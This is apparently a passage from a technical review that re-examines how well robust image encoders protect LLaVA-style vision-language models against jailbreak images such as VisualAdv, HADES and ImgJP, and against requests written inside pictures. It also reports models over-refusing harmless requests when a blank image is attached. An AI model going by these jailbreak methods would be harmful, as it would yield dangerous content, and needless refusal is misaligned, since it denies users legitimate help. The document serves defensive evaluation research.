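Schlarmann and colleagues sort the requests into four categories: identity (attacks on people for who they are), disinformation, crime, and x-risk (threats to humanity as a whole). Each cell below gives the harmful answers with the unperturbed image, then with perturbations of 16/255 and 64/255.

| Category | Requests | CLIP | TeCoA⁴ | FARE⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
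| Identity | 11 | 4 / 10 / 11 | 3 / 3 / 10 | 3 / 3 / 9 |
| Disinformation | 13 | 5 / 9 / 13 | 8 / 8 / 9 | 8 / 9 / 10 |
| Crime | 13 | 1 / 2 / 9 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 2 |
| X-risk | 3 | 2 / 3 / 3 | 2 / 2 / 3 | 1 / 2 / 2 |

At 64/255, the robust encoders still block most of the answers the attack adds about crime and disinformation, but almost none of those about identity. For identity, the attack adds seven answers with CLIP, seven with TeCoA and six with FARE. For crime, it adds eight with CLIP, none with TeCoA and one with FARE. The 58% figure for FARE therefore averages very different results across categories.

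The difference is probably due to the attack's target. The attack aims for derogatory sentences about groups, which are closest to the identity requests, and at 64/255 it seems to succeed even with a robust encoder. It has less effect on unrelated requests. If this explanation is right, an attack aimed at crime might draw out more harmful answers to crime requests than these counts suggest, but the experiment didn't test one.

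The baseline counts for some categories also differ between encoders. With an unperturbed image, LLaVA answers five requests for disinformation with CLIP and eight with either robust encoder, but one fewer identity request with the robust encoders. The language model is the same throughout, so either the new image vectors changed whether it refused some requests or the answers vary by chance. A difference of three requests is too small to tell which. The baseline gives no evidence that a robust encoder makes LLaVA refuse more.

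### How much forty requests can show

With 40 requests, the uncertainty is large. The paper gives no intervals, but its counts are enough to compute them. These are 95% Wilson intervals, a standard choice for small samples:

| Budget | CLIP | FARE⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 12/40 (18–45%) | 13/40 (20–48%) |
| 16/255 | 24/40 (45–74%) | 15/40 (24–53%) |
| 32/255 | 28/40 (55–82%) | 16/40 (26–55%) |
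| 64/255 | 36/40 (77–96%) | 23/40 (42–71%) |

Both models received the same 40 requests, so the overlap between the intervals for 24 and 15 at 16/255 is a poor test of whether the difference is due to chance. Only the requests that one model answered and the other refused give information about which encoder is better.

LLaVA answered nine more requests with CLIP than with FARE. If the two models differed only on those nine, chance would produce such a one-sided result only about once in 250 tries. The paper doesn't list the answers request by request, so LLaVA may also have refused some requests with CLIP that it answered with FARE. The counts in the four categories allow at most six such requests. For example, LLaVA refused only one identity request with CLIP, so that category can include at most one.

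In that worst case, the models would differ on 21 requests, split 15 to 6, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. The difference at 16/255 is therefore probably real, but the published counts aren't enough to be certain. The evidence is stronger at 64/255, where even the separate intervals don't overlap.

The 83% figure is much less certain than the existence of a difference, because it depends on just two added answers with FARE. One more such answer would lower it to 75%, and three more would lower it to 58%.

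The intervals also leave out some uncertainty. They treat the 40 requests as a random sample of harmful requests, although somebody picked them by hand. Every answer in a cell also depends on the same perturbed image, so a second run of the attack might produce a more or less effective image and change the count.

### A weak attack can make an encoder look strong

Schlarmann and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary and write that it "might overestimate robustness". The planted-sentence test in *Double Visual Defense* gives reason to take this possibility seriously.

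That attack succeeded against LLaVA with a FARE encoder in 65% of attempts at 16/255, so the encoder is not generally robust at that perturbation budget. Yet VisualAdv adds only two harmful answers at 16/255 and three at 32/255.

One possible explanation is that VisualAdv is a harder attack to carry out. In the planted-sentence test, the attacker computes a new image for every attempt, and nothing in particular makes the model resist a false caption. VisualAdv needs one image that works for 40 different requests, many of which the language model tends to refuse. If this explanation is right, the protection would work only against images that an attacker wants to reuse, and a user with a single request could make an image for that request alone.

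The other possibility is that the search failed. A robust encoder's output changes less with each small change to the pixels, so a search with settings that work well against CLIP may stop too early against FARE. A longer or better-tuned search might find images that draw out many more harmful answers within the same perturbation budget.

The published results can't distinguish between these explanations. Under either one, the counts with both FARE and CLIP are a minimum for what an attacker could achieve. At 64/255, only four refusals remain with CLIP, compared with 17 with FARE, so better attacks would probably narrow the gap at that budget.

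### A larger test, scored for toxic language

Malik and colleagues ran VisualAdv on LLaVA with five set-ups, including their own versions of FARE and Sim-CLIP. The experiment is an independent check on those two methods, but not on the models they built themselves. They used perturbation budgets of 16/255, 64/255 and 128/255. The largest lets every pixel value change by half its full range, so it hardly restricts the attacker.

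The researchers combined the perturbed images with about 1,200 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for measuring how readily language models produce toxic language. Detoxify, an automatic classifier, gave each output a score from 0 to 1, and outputs above 0.5 counted as toxic. These are the numbers of outputs with at least one toxic attribute:

| Encoder in LLaVA | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
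|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE⁴ | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Sim-CLIP⁴ | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L with adversarial tuning | 196 | 252 | 261 |

At 16/255, every robust encoder cuts the number of toxic outputs by more than half. FARE reduces the total by 52% at 16/255 and by 41% at 64/255. In the test with 40 requests, which a different group ran with different prompts and scoring, the reductions were 38% and 36%.

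The results are very different at 128/255, where LLaVA with FARE produces 626 toxic outputs, more than with the original CLIP at any budget. Sim-CLIP reduces the total by only 16% at both larger budgets. The two models with AdvXLCLIP-L, the encoder trained adversarially on web images and captions, still produce only about half as many toxic outputs as the model with CLIP.

Detoxify, the scorer, measures obscenity, insults, threats and similar features of language rather than harmfulness in general. It would probably give a low score to a polite, accurate explanation of how to build a bomb and a high score to a rude refusal. With CLIP at 16/255, 443 of the 573 toxic outputs are obscene. The test therefore shows how easily an image can make LLaVA offensive, but it is less direct evidence of how easily an image can make it give dangerous instructions.

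For CLIP, the number of toxic outputs falls from 573 to 503 when the budget rises from 16/255 to 64/255, which also shows that the attack doesn't always find the best image. For the same starting picture, the larger budget permits every change that the smaller one does, so an attacker with the larger budget can always do at least as well. Part of the reason for the drop may be that the attack optimizes the image for a set of derogatory sentences, while the researchers count toxic outputs to other prompts.

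Whatever the reason, the result can be off by 70 outputs or more. At 128/255, FARE's count is only 85 higher than CLIP's, so another run might well reverse the order. It seems safest to conclude only that FARE gave no visible protection at this budget, not that it makes LLaVA worse. The difference of 10 to 21 outputs between the two AdvXLCLIP-L models is also too small to show that adversarial tuning helps.

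### Why the missing baseline matters

Malik and colleagues report no results with an unperturbed image. Their counts therefore can't be used to separate the harm added by the perturbation from the baseline, or to tell whether the baseline changes with the encoder.

The uncertainty this creates is large. Suppose that all five models produce the same number of toxic outputs without an attack, and that the attack never lowers the number. The shared baseline could then be anything from 0 to 196, the lowest count in the table. At 16/255, the share of the added harm that each encoder removes would lie within these ranges:

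| Encoder in LLaVA | Baseline of 0 | Baseline of 196 |
|---|---|---|
| FARE⁴ | 52% | 79% |
| Sim-CLIP⁴ | 58% | 89% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 62% | 94% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L with adversarial tuning | 66% | 100% |

So the same counts would fit an encoder that stops two thirds of the attack and one that stops all of it.

Malik and colleagues' models may differ in how much toxic language they produce even without an attack. In the test with 40 requests, Schlarmann and colleagues changed only the encoder and left the language model's weights alone. Malik and colleagues trained the projector and the language model around AdvXLCLIP-L, and in one version also trained them on attacked images. If this training made the language model less prone to toxic language in general, some of the fall from 573 to 217 would not be due to robustness.

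The separate counts for each attribute give some indirect evidence. Many prompts in a toxicity dataset probably lead to swearing without any attack, so the obscenity count is likely to contain a lot of baseline harm. Attacks on people's identity should contain less of it, because they are what VisualAdv specifically aims for. These are the outputs that Detoxify flagged for identity attacks:

| Encoder in LLaVA | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
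|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 131 | 72 | 104 |
| FARE⁴ | 12 | 59 | 40 |
| Sim-CLIP⁴ | 11 | 37 | 40 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 16 | 23 | 35 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L with adversarial tuning | 12 | 16 | 30 |

At 16/255, all the robust encoders remove around 90% of these outputs, though FARE removes only about half of the obscene ones. This would be expected if the encoders stop most of the outputs the attack adds and leave the baseline unchanged. At 64/255, FARE reduces identity attacks by only 18%. This agrees with the test of 40 requests, where LLaVA at the same budget answered 11 identity requests with CLIP and nine with FARE.

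But the pattern doesn't always hold. At 128/255, FARE has far fewer identity attacks than CLIP but more toxic outputs overall, mostly because of obscenity. The attribute counts only weakly support the split, and one column of results with unperturbed images would have been much better evidence.

### Sim-CLIP as a defence against jailbreak images

In their second paper on Sim-CLIP, Hossain and Imteaj test their hypothesis that its training also works against jailbreak images. They train the encoder, which they call Sim-CLIP+, with the same loss as Sim-CLIP.

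Hossain and Imteaj tested Sim-CLIP+ against three attacks, VisualAdv, ImgJP and HADES. Like VisualAdv, ImgJP uses a perturbed image, but it searches directly for one that makes the model comply with harmful requests, and it can set pixels to any value. HADES combines a perturbation with visibly harmful content. They included HADES for completeness, since their defence is mainly meant for the other two attacks. They report that Sim-CLIP+ substantially improves robustness to jailbreak attacks while maintaining high accuracy on clean images.

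Part of their explanation, that the training makes attacks harder by "effectively obfuscating gradients", is worrying. If a defence only hides gradients, a search for damaging images can fail even though such images still exist, and an attacker may find them by another method or on another model. Such a defence would do well in these tests without being much safer.

This is probably loose wording. In the captioning tests by Malik and colleagues, gradient-based attacks worked well against LLaVA with Sim-CLIP, so the model's gradients are evidently still useful to an attacker.

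Hossain and Imteaj describe the usual practice as computing the images on a surrogate model and then using them on the model being tested. If the surrogate contains the original CLIP, this is an easy test for a robust encoder. In the captioning experiments, images computed against CLIP had almost no effect on models with FARE or TeCoA. A low harm rate with transferred images therefore doesn't show how a model would respond to images computed with the robust encoder's own weights.

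The white-box test by Malik and colleagues is a useful independent check on the hypothesis, even though they retrained the original Sim-CLIP at a higher resolution. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, Sim-CLIP reduced toxic outputs by 58%, slightly more than FARE. At 64/255 and 128/255, it reduced them by only 16%. The hypothesis holds fairly well at the smallest budget and rather poorly at the others. The larger budgets matter more in practice, because a user who makes his own image has no reason to keep the perturbation small.

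### Does visual robustness carry over to jailbreaks?

Malik and colleagues list among their main findings that visual robustness generalizes to jailbreak threats, since their models produced much less toxic content without any training against jailbreaks. The evidence is good if "jailbreak threats" means images perturbed with VisualAdv at 16/255. Every robust encoder in both sets of published counts reduces the number of harmful or toxic answers at that budget, and the test with 40 requests suggests that most of the added harm disappears.

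The evidence is mixed for the stronger claim that the more robust an encoder is on ordinary tasks, the more it protects against jailbreak images. Under the strongest attack at 8/255, AdvXLCLIP-L's average caption score is more than three times FARE's. But it produces only 21% fewer toxic outputs than FARE at 16/255 and 9% fewer at 64/255, although the reduction reaches 57% at 128/255.

A better encoder may have little left to remove at 16/255 if the model would produce most of the remaining harmful outputs even with unperturbed images. This can't be checked without results for those images.

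Caption robustness also doesn't predict whether FARE or Sim-CLIP produces fewer toxic outputs. Their caption scores under that attack are similar, but Sim-CLIP produces fewer toxic outputs than FARE at 16/255, many more at 64/255 and fewer again at 128/255. FARE is far more robust than CLIP on every captioning test but loses its advantage at 128/255, so robustness to small perturbations doesn't guarantee robustness to the much larger ones a user can make.

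The claim is weakest if it covers every way of getting a harmful answer. In the test with 40 requests, typing the request and attaching a harmless picture drew a harmful answer about as often with a robust encoder as with CLIP. This method requires no gradients or access to the model's weights.

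## Harmful images that contain no perturbation

A user can ask for a harmful answer without computing a perturbation, by photographing a handwritten request or printing the words on a blank image. The user can also put the part that would reveal the request as harmful in a picture, for instance by photographing a half-built bomb and typing "How do I finish this?" Anyone who looks at such a picture can see the harmful part.

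In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik and colleagues report that LLaVA gave harmful answers less often with robust encoders, even when the images contained no perturbation. In principle, a robust encoder should make little difference to these inputs. Either something about these encoders makes the model safer, or the model is worse at recognizing what the user is asking for.

### Why robust training leaves visible content alone

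FARE trains an image encoder to give each image the vector that the original CLIP gave it, so a perfectly trained encoder would not change LLaVA's answer to a photograph of a written request for bomb-making instructions. It would also prevent small changes to the pixels from garbling the request.

Legible text is also far outside the range of changes that robust training covers. Suppose a page has black letters, with a pixel value of 0, on white paper, with a value of 255. Training at 4/255 around an image of a blank page covers letters with values of 251 or higher, which are too faint for a person to notice. A perfectly trained encoder would give a page with such letters the same vector as the blank page. Black letters differ from the paper by over 60 times the 4/255 limit, and the training doesn't push the encoder to ignore them.

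The same is true of scenes. A photograph of a bomb and one of ordinary plumbing differ by much more than 4/255 in many pixels, and the encoder must give them different vectors for the model to tell them apart. A model can refuse only what it recognises, so a more faithful encoder could even make it safer if the language model has learned to refuse such requests.

This argument applies most strictly to FARE. AdvXL's encoders are not tied to CLIP's vectors, but their training on web captions still rewards them for conveying what a picture shows, including dangerous objects.

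### How often models answer such requests

MM-SafetyBench (2024) is a common benchmark for these inputs and covers 13 kinds of harm. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) describes its four conditions. In one, the model receives the request as text only. In the other three, it also receives a picture that an image generator made for the request, the request's key phrase printed on a white background, or both.

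*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* added a condition in which the whole instruction is in the image. With the same wording, the three models it tested gave harmful answers more often, on average across the 13 kinds of harm. This increase was in addition to the effect of the benchmark's own pictures. Whether these models refused therefore depended partly on whether they received the words as text or in an image.

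In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) kept the harmful request constant across 313 prompts. Most of the five models they tested seldom complied with text alone or with an unrelated harmless image, but complied much more often when the image was part of the attack. In the test by Schlarmann and colleagues, however, LLaVA-1.5 answered 30% of typed requests with a harmless image attached. In a model that reliably refuses typed requests, a larger share of the remaining harm would come through images.

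Models already differed considerably in 2024 in how well they resisted harmful images. *MultiTrust* (2024) used 600 image-text pairs in which the image contained a harmful request, wording meant to weaken the model's refusals, or both. GPT-4-Vision and Claude 3 resisted better than the open models and the other commercial ones. When the harmful request was in the typed text, some of the other models, including Qwen-VL-Plus, detected the risk and refused.

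Some newer benchmarks test requests that are harmful only when paired with a particular image. *SafeRI* (2026) uses one of them, MSSBench, which measures whether a model adapts its answer to risks that depend on the image. For example, a user might photograph a bottle of tablets and ask, "Can I take four of these?" The question is the same for vitamin C and for a strong painkiller, so a safe answer depends on reading the label.

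Comparisons between encoders depend on how researchers count harmful answers. *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety* (2026) drew 202 questions from MM-SafetyBench and had a language model judge whether each final answer was unsafe. *SafeRI* instead reports the share of safe answers. On either measure, a model can score well by refusing the request or by misunderstanding it and answering a different, harmless question.

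### Robust encoders against visible content

The most direct test of robust encoders on visible content uses HADES, an attack that moves the harmful part of a request from the text into the image. Malik and colleagues used its black-box version, which needs no gradients and adds no perturbation. The text refers to the image instead of naming the harmful thing, and the image shows the missing keyword in print alongside a generated picture of harmful content.

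The test had 600 harmful instructions in four categories, and a separate model, Beaver-7B, judged the answers. These are the harmful-answer rates, in per cent:

| Encoder in LLaVA | Animals | Finance | Privacy | Violence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 44.0 | 59.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 | 62.4 |
| FARE⁴ | 33.7 | 52.4 | 65.3 | 72.3 | 55.9 |
| Sim-CLIP⁴ | 31.9 | 52.4 | 66.1 | 72.7 | 55.8 |
| AdvXL-G | 30.2 | 43.0 | 53.9 | 65.1 | 48.1 |
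| AdvXL-H | 27.6 | 38.1 | 51.1 | 64.9 | 45.4 |

All four robust encoders have lower rates than CLIP in every category. If the 600 instructions were a random sample, the 95% interval for the average reduction would be about 1 to 12 points for FARE and 11 to 23 points for AdvXL-H. The AdvXL-H reduction is therefore too large to be due to sampling chance, while the FARE reduction is probably real but could be very small.

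Against this attack, LLaVA with the best encoder still gave harmful answers to 45% of the requests, and to 65% of those in the violence category. Malik and colleagues therefore overstate their models' resistance to this attack when they describe them as resilient to both white-box and black-box jailbreaks. FARE achieved a relative reduction of only 10% in harmful answers, although it had reduced the number of toxic outputs by 52% when the images were perturbed at 16/255.

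As with the VisualAdv test, the paper gives no baseline for how often each model answers the original requests as plain text or with a harmless picture attached. Chen and colleagues also point out that HADES changes the wording of the request as well as the image, so its results can't separate the effects of the two.

One possible explanation for the drop is that FARE's vectors differ somewhat from CLIP's even on unperturbed pictures. This difference could affect the language model's refusals or make the picture harder for it to understand. With the AdvXL encoders, the retrained language model may also refuse more readily.

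### The same attack with a perturbation added

Hossain and Imteaj also tested HADES, but in its full version, which adds a perturbation to the visible content. They computed the images on another model, MiniGPT-4, and used them on two versions of LLaVA with different language models. Beaver-7B again judged the answers. The harmful-answer rates in per cent were:

| Encoder in LLaVA | Llama-2-13B, violence | Llama-2-13B, toxicity | Vicuna-7B, violence | Vicuna-7B, toxicity |
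|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 84.0 | 82.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 |
| FARE⁴ | 74.5 | 76.3 | 77.0 | 74.3 |
| Sim-CLIP+⁴ | 64.1 | 73.3 | 72.3 | 74.0 |

The reductions range from 6 to 24 points. These images contain a perturbation, which a robust encoder can counter, so the reductions alone provide little evidence about visible content.

They become more informative next to the results from *Robust-LLaVA*. Both papers tested the violence category on a LLaVA with Vicuna-7B and used the same judge. The main difference is that only Hossain and Imteaj added a perturbation:

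| Encoder | Visible content only | Visible content and perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 77.2 | 96.0 |
| FARE⁴ | 72.3 | 77.0 |
| Sim-CLIP⁴ or Sim-CLIP+⁴ | 72.7 | 72.3 |

With CLIP, the rate is 19 points higher when the images contain a perturbation. With FARE it is 5 points higher, and with the two versions of Sim-CLIP, which were trained with the same loss, there is no difference. A robust encoder would produce this pattern if it cancelled most of the harm added by the perturbation but left most of the harm from the visible content. The two groups used separately trained encoders and may have used different versions of LLaVA, so a gap of a few points is not meaningful. The 19-point gap with CLIP is harder to dismiss, though it also compares results from two laboratories.

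If this reading is right, most of the improvement that Hossain and Imteaj found with Vicuna-7B on violence came from cancelling the perturbation. An attacker could omit the perturbation and still get harmful answers to more than 70% of the violent requests with either FARE or Sim-CLIP. Neither paper tested TeCoA on these inputs.

### Whether the model can still read the request

The robust encoders may have lowered the harmful-answer rate by making text in images harder to read. In HADES, the typed text doesn't name the harmful thing, so a model that can't read the keyword printed in the image may give a vague or irrelevant answer. Beaver-7B would probably classify that answer as harmless, even though the model didn't refuse the request.

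If a model never gives a harmful answer to a request it has misread, then

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{reads the request}) \times P(\text{complies} \mid \text{reads it})$$

Suppose LLaVA with CLIP understands 90% of the requests and complies with 70% of those, so its harmful-answer rate is 63%. Now suppose a robust encoder lowers the share it understands to 65%, while the model stays just as willing to comply. The rate falls to 45.5% without any additional refusals. These numbers are made up, but the resulting rates are close to those in the actual test with CLIP and AdvXL-H.

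Robust encoders do tend to read worse, as their TextVQA scores on clean pictures showed. For the models in the HADES test, *Robust-LLaVA* gives these figures:

| Encoder in LLaVA | TextVQA accuracy, clean (%) | Harmful-answer rate on HADES (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 44.1 | 62.4 |
| FARE⁴ | 33.4 | 55.9 |
| AdvXL-H | 25.1 | 45.4 |
| Sim-CLIP⁴ | 24.9 | 55.8 |
| AdvXL-G | 24.3 | 48.1 |

The model that reads best gives the most harmful answers, which fits the explanation, but there are only five models. Reading ability, as TextVQA measures it, also can't account for the whole pattern. LLaVA reads about equally well with Sim-CLIP and AdvXL-H, and captions clean COCO pictures about equally well (106.8 and 108.4), yet its harmful-answer rate is 10 points lower with AdvXL-H. It reads much better with FARE than with Sim-CLIP, but its harmful-answer rate is the same with both.

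The results for the four categories don't settle the matter either. With AdvXL-H, the rate falls by 22 points for finance and 18 for privacy, but by only 12 for violence. This could be because an image generator can depict violence without words, whereas fraud is hard to recognise unless the model reads the keyword. But with FARE and Sim-CLIP, the rate falls most in the animal category, and it isn't obvious why reading would matter most there.

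TextVQA may also be the wrong measure. Its questions are often about small or slanted text in a busy photograph, such as the name on a shop sign. HADES shows a single keyword, which may be much easier to read. If a model that fails on the shop sign can still read the keyword nearly every time, poor reading would explain almost none of the drop. Malik and colleagues could easily test this by asking each model to copy out the text in the HADES images, but they don't report doing so.

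*MultiTrust* kept the text in its images short and the images square, so that resizing would not make the words unreadable. *Seeing the Threat* (2025) asked models what text such images contained, and found that LLaVA couldn't read the words accurately but two other models could.

*Seeing the Threat* also describes those two models as robustly aligned, and their results suggest that a model can read a harmful request well and still handle it safely. The two models probably differ from LLaVA in many other ways, including how their developers trained them to refuse.

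Besides legibility, adversarial training can change how closely a model's text and image embeddings align. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) links this alignment to the success of attacks that use text in images. Two encoders with the same TextVQA accuracy might therefore convey a printed keyword differently, which could help explain the gap between Sim-CLIP and AdvXL-H.

Hossain and Imteaj give no reading scores, but they report almost no loss on ordinary pictures. When LLaVA with Vicuna-7B used Sim-CLIP+, its COCO score fell from 118.9 to 115.3 and its accuracy on OKVQA rose from 54.3% to 55.7%. These results don't rule out poor vision as an explanation for the lower harm rates, because neither task is mainly about reading. A model can caption a photograph of a bus without being able to read the bus's number.

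If poor reading is the explanation, it offers little safety, because the protection would disappear whenever the text was clear enough for the model to read. Poor reading would also affect ordinary users on every picture with writing in it, including the photographed bottle of tablets, where misreading the label could cause harm.

### An encoder that is both robust and able to read

Testing LLaVA with AdvXLCLIP-H could help show whether a robust encoder makes the model safer or just worse at reading text in images. LLaVA reads almost as well with AdvXLCLIP-H as with CLIP, and AdvXLCLIP-H is the most robust encoder in the main comparison by Malik and colleagues. If LLaVA gave far fewer harmful answers with AdvXLCLIP-H than with CLIP, poor reading would be an unlikely reason.

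A comparison with AdvXL-H would be even more useful. The two encoders are both robust and the same size, but AdvXL-H's extra training on ImageNet labels left LLaVA with only half the reading accuracy.

The design would be complete with a model that reads poorly and isn't robust. *Robust-LLaVA* contains one, a LLaVA built on a standard ViT-L/14 that its developers trained on ImageNet without perturbations. The four models compare as follows:

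| Encoder in LLaVA | COCO score at 4/255 | TextVQA accuracy, clean (%) | Harmful-answer rate on HADES (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 12.9 | 42.9 | 62.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | 109.7 | 42.3 | not reported |
| AdvXL-H | 92.1 | 21.0 | 45.4 |
| Standard ImageNet ViT-L/14 | 6.7 | 11.2 | not reported |

The scores under attack come from a single APGD run per picture. The HADES rates and both scores for the standard ViT-L/14 come from the 2025 paper. The other scores come from the 2026 paper, for which the researchers retrained the models.

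The two explanations predict opposite results for the missing entries. If robustness lowers the harmful-answer rate, LLaVA's rate should be near 45% with AdvXLCLIP-H and near 62% with the standard ViT-L/14. If poor reading lowers it, the rate should be near 62% with AdvXLCLIP-H and at 45% or below with the standard ViT-L/14. Both effects could be present, and the rates would then fall in between.

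To control for the separate training of each language model, the researchers would also have to send every request in full as text alone. The judge should count refusals separately from irrelevant answers, since only refusals show that the model recognised the harm.

Neither paper by Malik and colleagues makes this comparison. The 2025 paper includes the HADES test but not AdvXLCLIP-H. The 2026 paper includes AdvXLCLIP-H, but its only jailbreak test uses perturbed images. The other papers on robust encoders discussed above also lack the comparison. All four models already exist, so filling in the table would mostly mean running HADES on two more of them.

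## Refusal in the language model and defences that train or filter the whole system

When a vision-language model has read a harmful request correctly, its language model determines whether it refuses. Developers have often used only text to train the language model to refuse, before connecting it to an image encoder, and a robust encoder doesn't change that training. Other defences train the language model to refuse harmful requests that come with images, or check and clean the model's inputs and outputs.

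### Where the refusal happens

Gupta and Chakraborty (2026, *When Safety Overrides Vision*) gave vision-language models the same pictures and questions under an ordinary instruction and under one that stressed safety. With the safety instruction, the models often declined questions that they could otherwise answer correctly. The change appeared in the late hidden states, the vectors a language model computes on its way to an answer. When the researchers suppressed the part of these vectors related to refusal, the models answered again, without retraining and with the same picture, so they still had the information from the picture when they refused. These refusals were unnecessary, though, and refusals of harmful requests may work somewhat differently.

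Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, studied how pictures interfere with this decision. They collected harmful and harmless requests with related pictures, and made a text version of each by replacing the picture with a caption. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify harmful requests from the hidden states of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. Probes in the middle layers were right about 90% of the time on the text versions, but only about 65% of the time on the versions with pictures. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

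Zou and colleagues also applied the probe trained on text to the requests with pictures. It labelled about 95% of the harmless requests as safe, but also about 70% of the harmful ones. Adding a picture had moved the hidden states towards those of harmless text requests, and requests whose states moved further in that direction were more likely to get a harmful answer.

Some of the gap may come from the captions. A vision-language model wrote each caption after seeing the request, so the danger may be more explicit in the caption than in the picture.

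More harmful content in an image can make some vision-language models more likely to give a harmful answer. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on HADES images with different amounts of harmful visual content. As the amount increased, the attacks succeeded more often and the model's hidden states shifted further in a direction linked to successful jailbreaks. *Steering to Say No* (2026) describes vision as a weak contributor to refusal and adds a training term to strengthen its influence.

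### What a blank image does to refusals

An image can change refusals even when it shows nothing. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, sent models the same typed requests with and without a blank white image. They used harmful requests and harmless ones on sensitive topics, such as questions about privacy or self-harm. Each rate below comes from 100 requests, first without the image and then with it:

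| Model | Harmless requests refused (%) | Harmful requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 → 63 | 18 → 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12 → 46 | 6 → 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11 → 34 | 11 → 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 → 13 | 14 → 13 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38 → 37 | 4 → 7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 48 → 55 | 5 → 2 |
| Pixtral-12B | 4 → 2 | 48 → 81 |

The image made three of the four commercial models refuse more often and hardly affected the fourth. It made Pixtral-12B, an open model, answer harmful requests much more often. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which most tests of robust encoders use, also answered more of them, with an increase of 39 points. In the test by Schlarmann and colleagues, LLaVA answered 12 of 40 harmful requests with an unperturbed image. Some of those 12 answers may be due to the mere presence of an image.

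Refusals also varied with the colour or size of a blank image. Of 100 harmless requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 22 more with a black image than with a white one. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 16 more with a large white image than with a small one. These images carry no information about the request, so the differences can't reflect a better judgement of risk.

Changing the encoder could plausibly make the model refuse more or less often, as changing colour or size does. If the harm rate falls after the change, the model may just be refusing more requests of every kind, so researchers should also count refusals of harmless requests.

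### What retraining does to refusals

Researchers disagree about whether visual instruction tuning, the training stage in which a model learns to answer questions about pictures, weakens refusals. Zou and colleagues report that the developers of the VLGuard safety dataset attribute this weakening to forgetting during the tuning and to harmful content in the training data. Several other studies found that the language model lost very little of its safety.

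The two sides may partly be measuring different things, because a language model can keep refusing harmful text requests but fail to refuse them when they come with an image. Zou and colleagues cite a 28.36% increase in attack success on LLaVA-1.5-13B when the harmful content moved from the text into the image. Gulati and Raval (2026), cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that narrow fine-tuning sharply changed a vision-language model's safety behaviour, and that tests with images revealed much more of the damage than text-only tests.

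Models in the same family can also differ a lot. Zhang and colleagues tested three generations of Qwen models and found that the blank image raised refusals of harmless requests by 8 points in the oldest, 1 point in the next and 28 points in the newest. Only the last increase was statistically significant.

Retraining a model around a new encoder, as Malik and colleagues did with AdvXLCLIP-L, can by itself change the baseline harm rate. A fair comparison needs a LLaVA with the original CLIP, retrained on the same data with the same settings.

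Suppose a downloaded LLaVA answers 30 of 100 harmful requests with a clean picture and 60 with a perturbed one, while a LLaVA retrained around a robust encoder answers 20 and 30. The encoder seems to prevent 30 harmful answers under attack. But if a LLaVA retrained with CLIP answers 20 and 50, the retraining prevents 10 of the 30 and the robust encoder only 20. Training each model more than once would show how much these counts vary by chance.

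### Adversarial training that teaches refusal

Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, leave the encoder alone and train the parts that come after it. Their method, ProEAT, begins with the projector. PGD perturbs a picture so that the projector's output moves as far as possible, and the weight update then reduces the distance:

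$$L_{\text{projector}} = \lVert F_p(x_{\text{adv}}) - F_p(x) \rVert^2$$

Here $F_p(x)$ is the projector's output for the clean picture and $F_p(x_{\text{adv}})$ is its output for the perturbed one. A projector that outputs zeros for every picture would minimise this loss, but ProEAT's next stage also trains on ordinary conversations about pictures, which should prevent this.

In that stage, ProEAT trains the projector and the language model together while attacking both the picture and the text. The text attack, GCG, appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and keeps swapping tokens to make a harmful answer more likely. The main part of the loss is

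$$L = -w_{\text{adv}} \log P(y_{\text{reject}} \mid x_{\text{adv}}, t_{\text{adv}}) - w_{\text{normal}} \log P(y \mid x, t)$$

The first term rewards a refusal, $y_{\text{reject}}$, when the picture and text are under attack. The second rewards the right answer, $y$, to an ordinary picture $x$ and prompt $t$. Each of these terms is weighted in proportion to its recent average loss. If the refusal loss has averaged 3 and the ordinary loss 1, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so training concentrates on the task with the higher loss. A third term compares the model with a reference copy to keep its behaviour consistent.

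Lu and colleagues trained models with ProEAT on the models' usual instruction data and on 520 harmful questions paired with ImageNet photographs perturbed at up to 8/255. ProEAT teaches a model to refuse harmful questions, whereas adversarial instruction tuning teaches it to describe a perturbed picture correctly. ProEAT is therefore partly a form of safety fine-tuning, and improved scores may not come from robustness to perturbations.

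The researchers compared ProEAT with four other defences on LLaVA-1.5-7B. PAT adds an optimised prefix to the text, BlueSuffix cleans both the text and the image, and VLGuard is safety fine-tuning. These are the attack success rates, in per cent:

| Defence | Logic | Persuasion | Template | FigStep | Query-relevant images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 25 | 69 | 36 | 32 | 45.2 |
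| Robust encoder (FARE) | 68 | 28 | 64 | 34 | 25 | 43.8 |
| PAT | 36 | 11 | 64 | 37 | 25 | 34.6 |
| BlueSuffix | 21 | 5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 20.2 |
| VLGuard | 5 | 1 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 11.2 |
| ProEAT | 0 | 1 | 8 | 18 | 0 | 5.4 |

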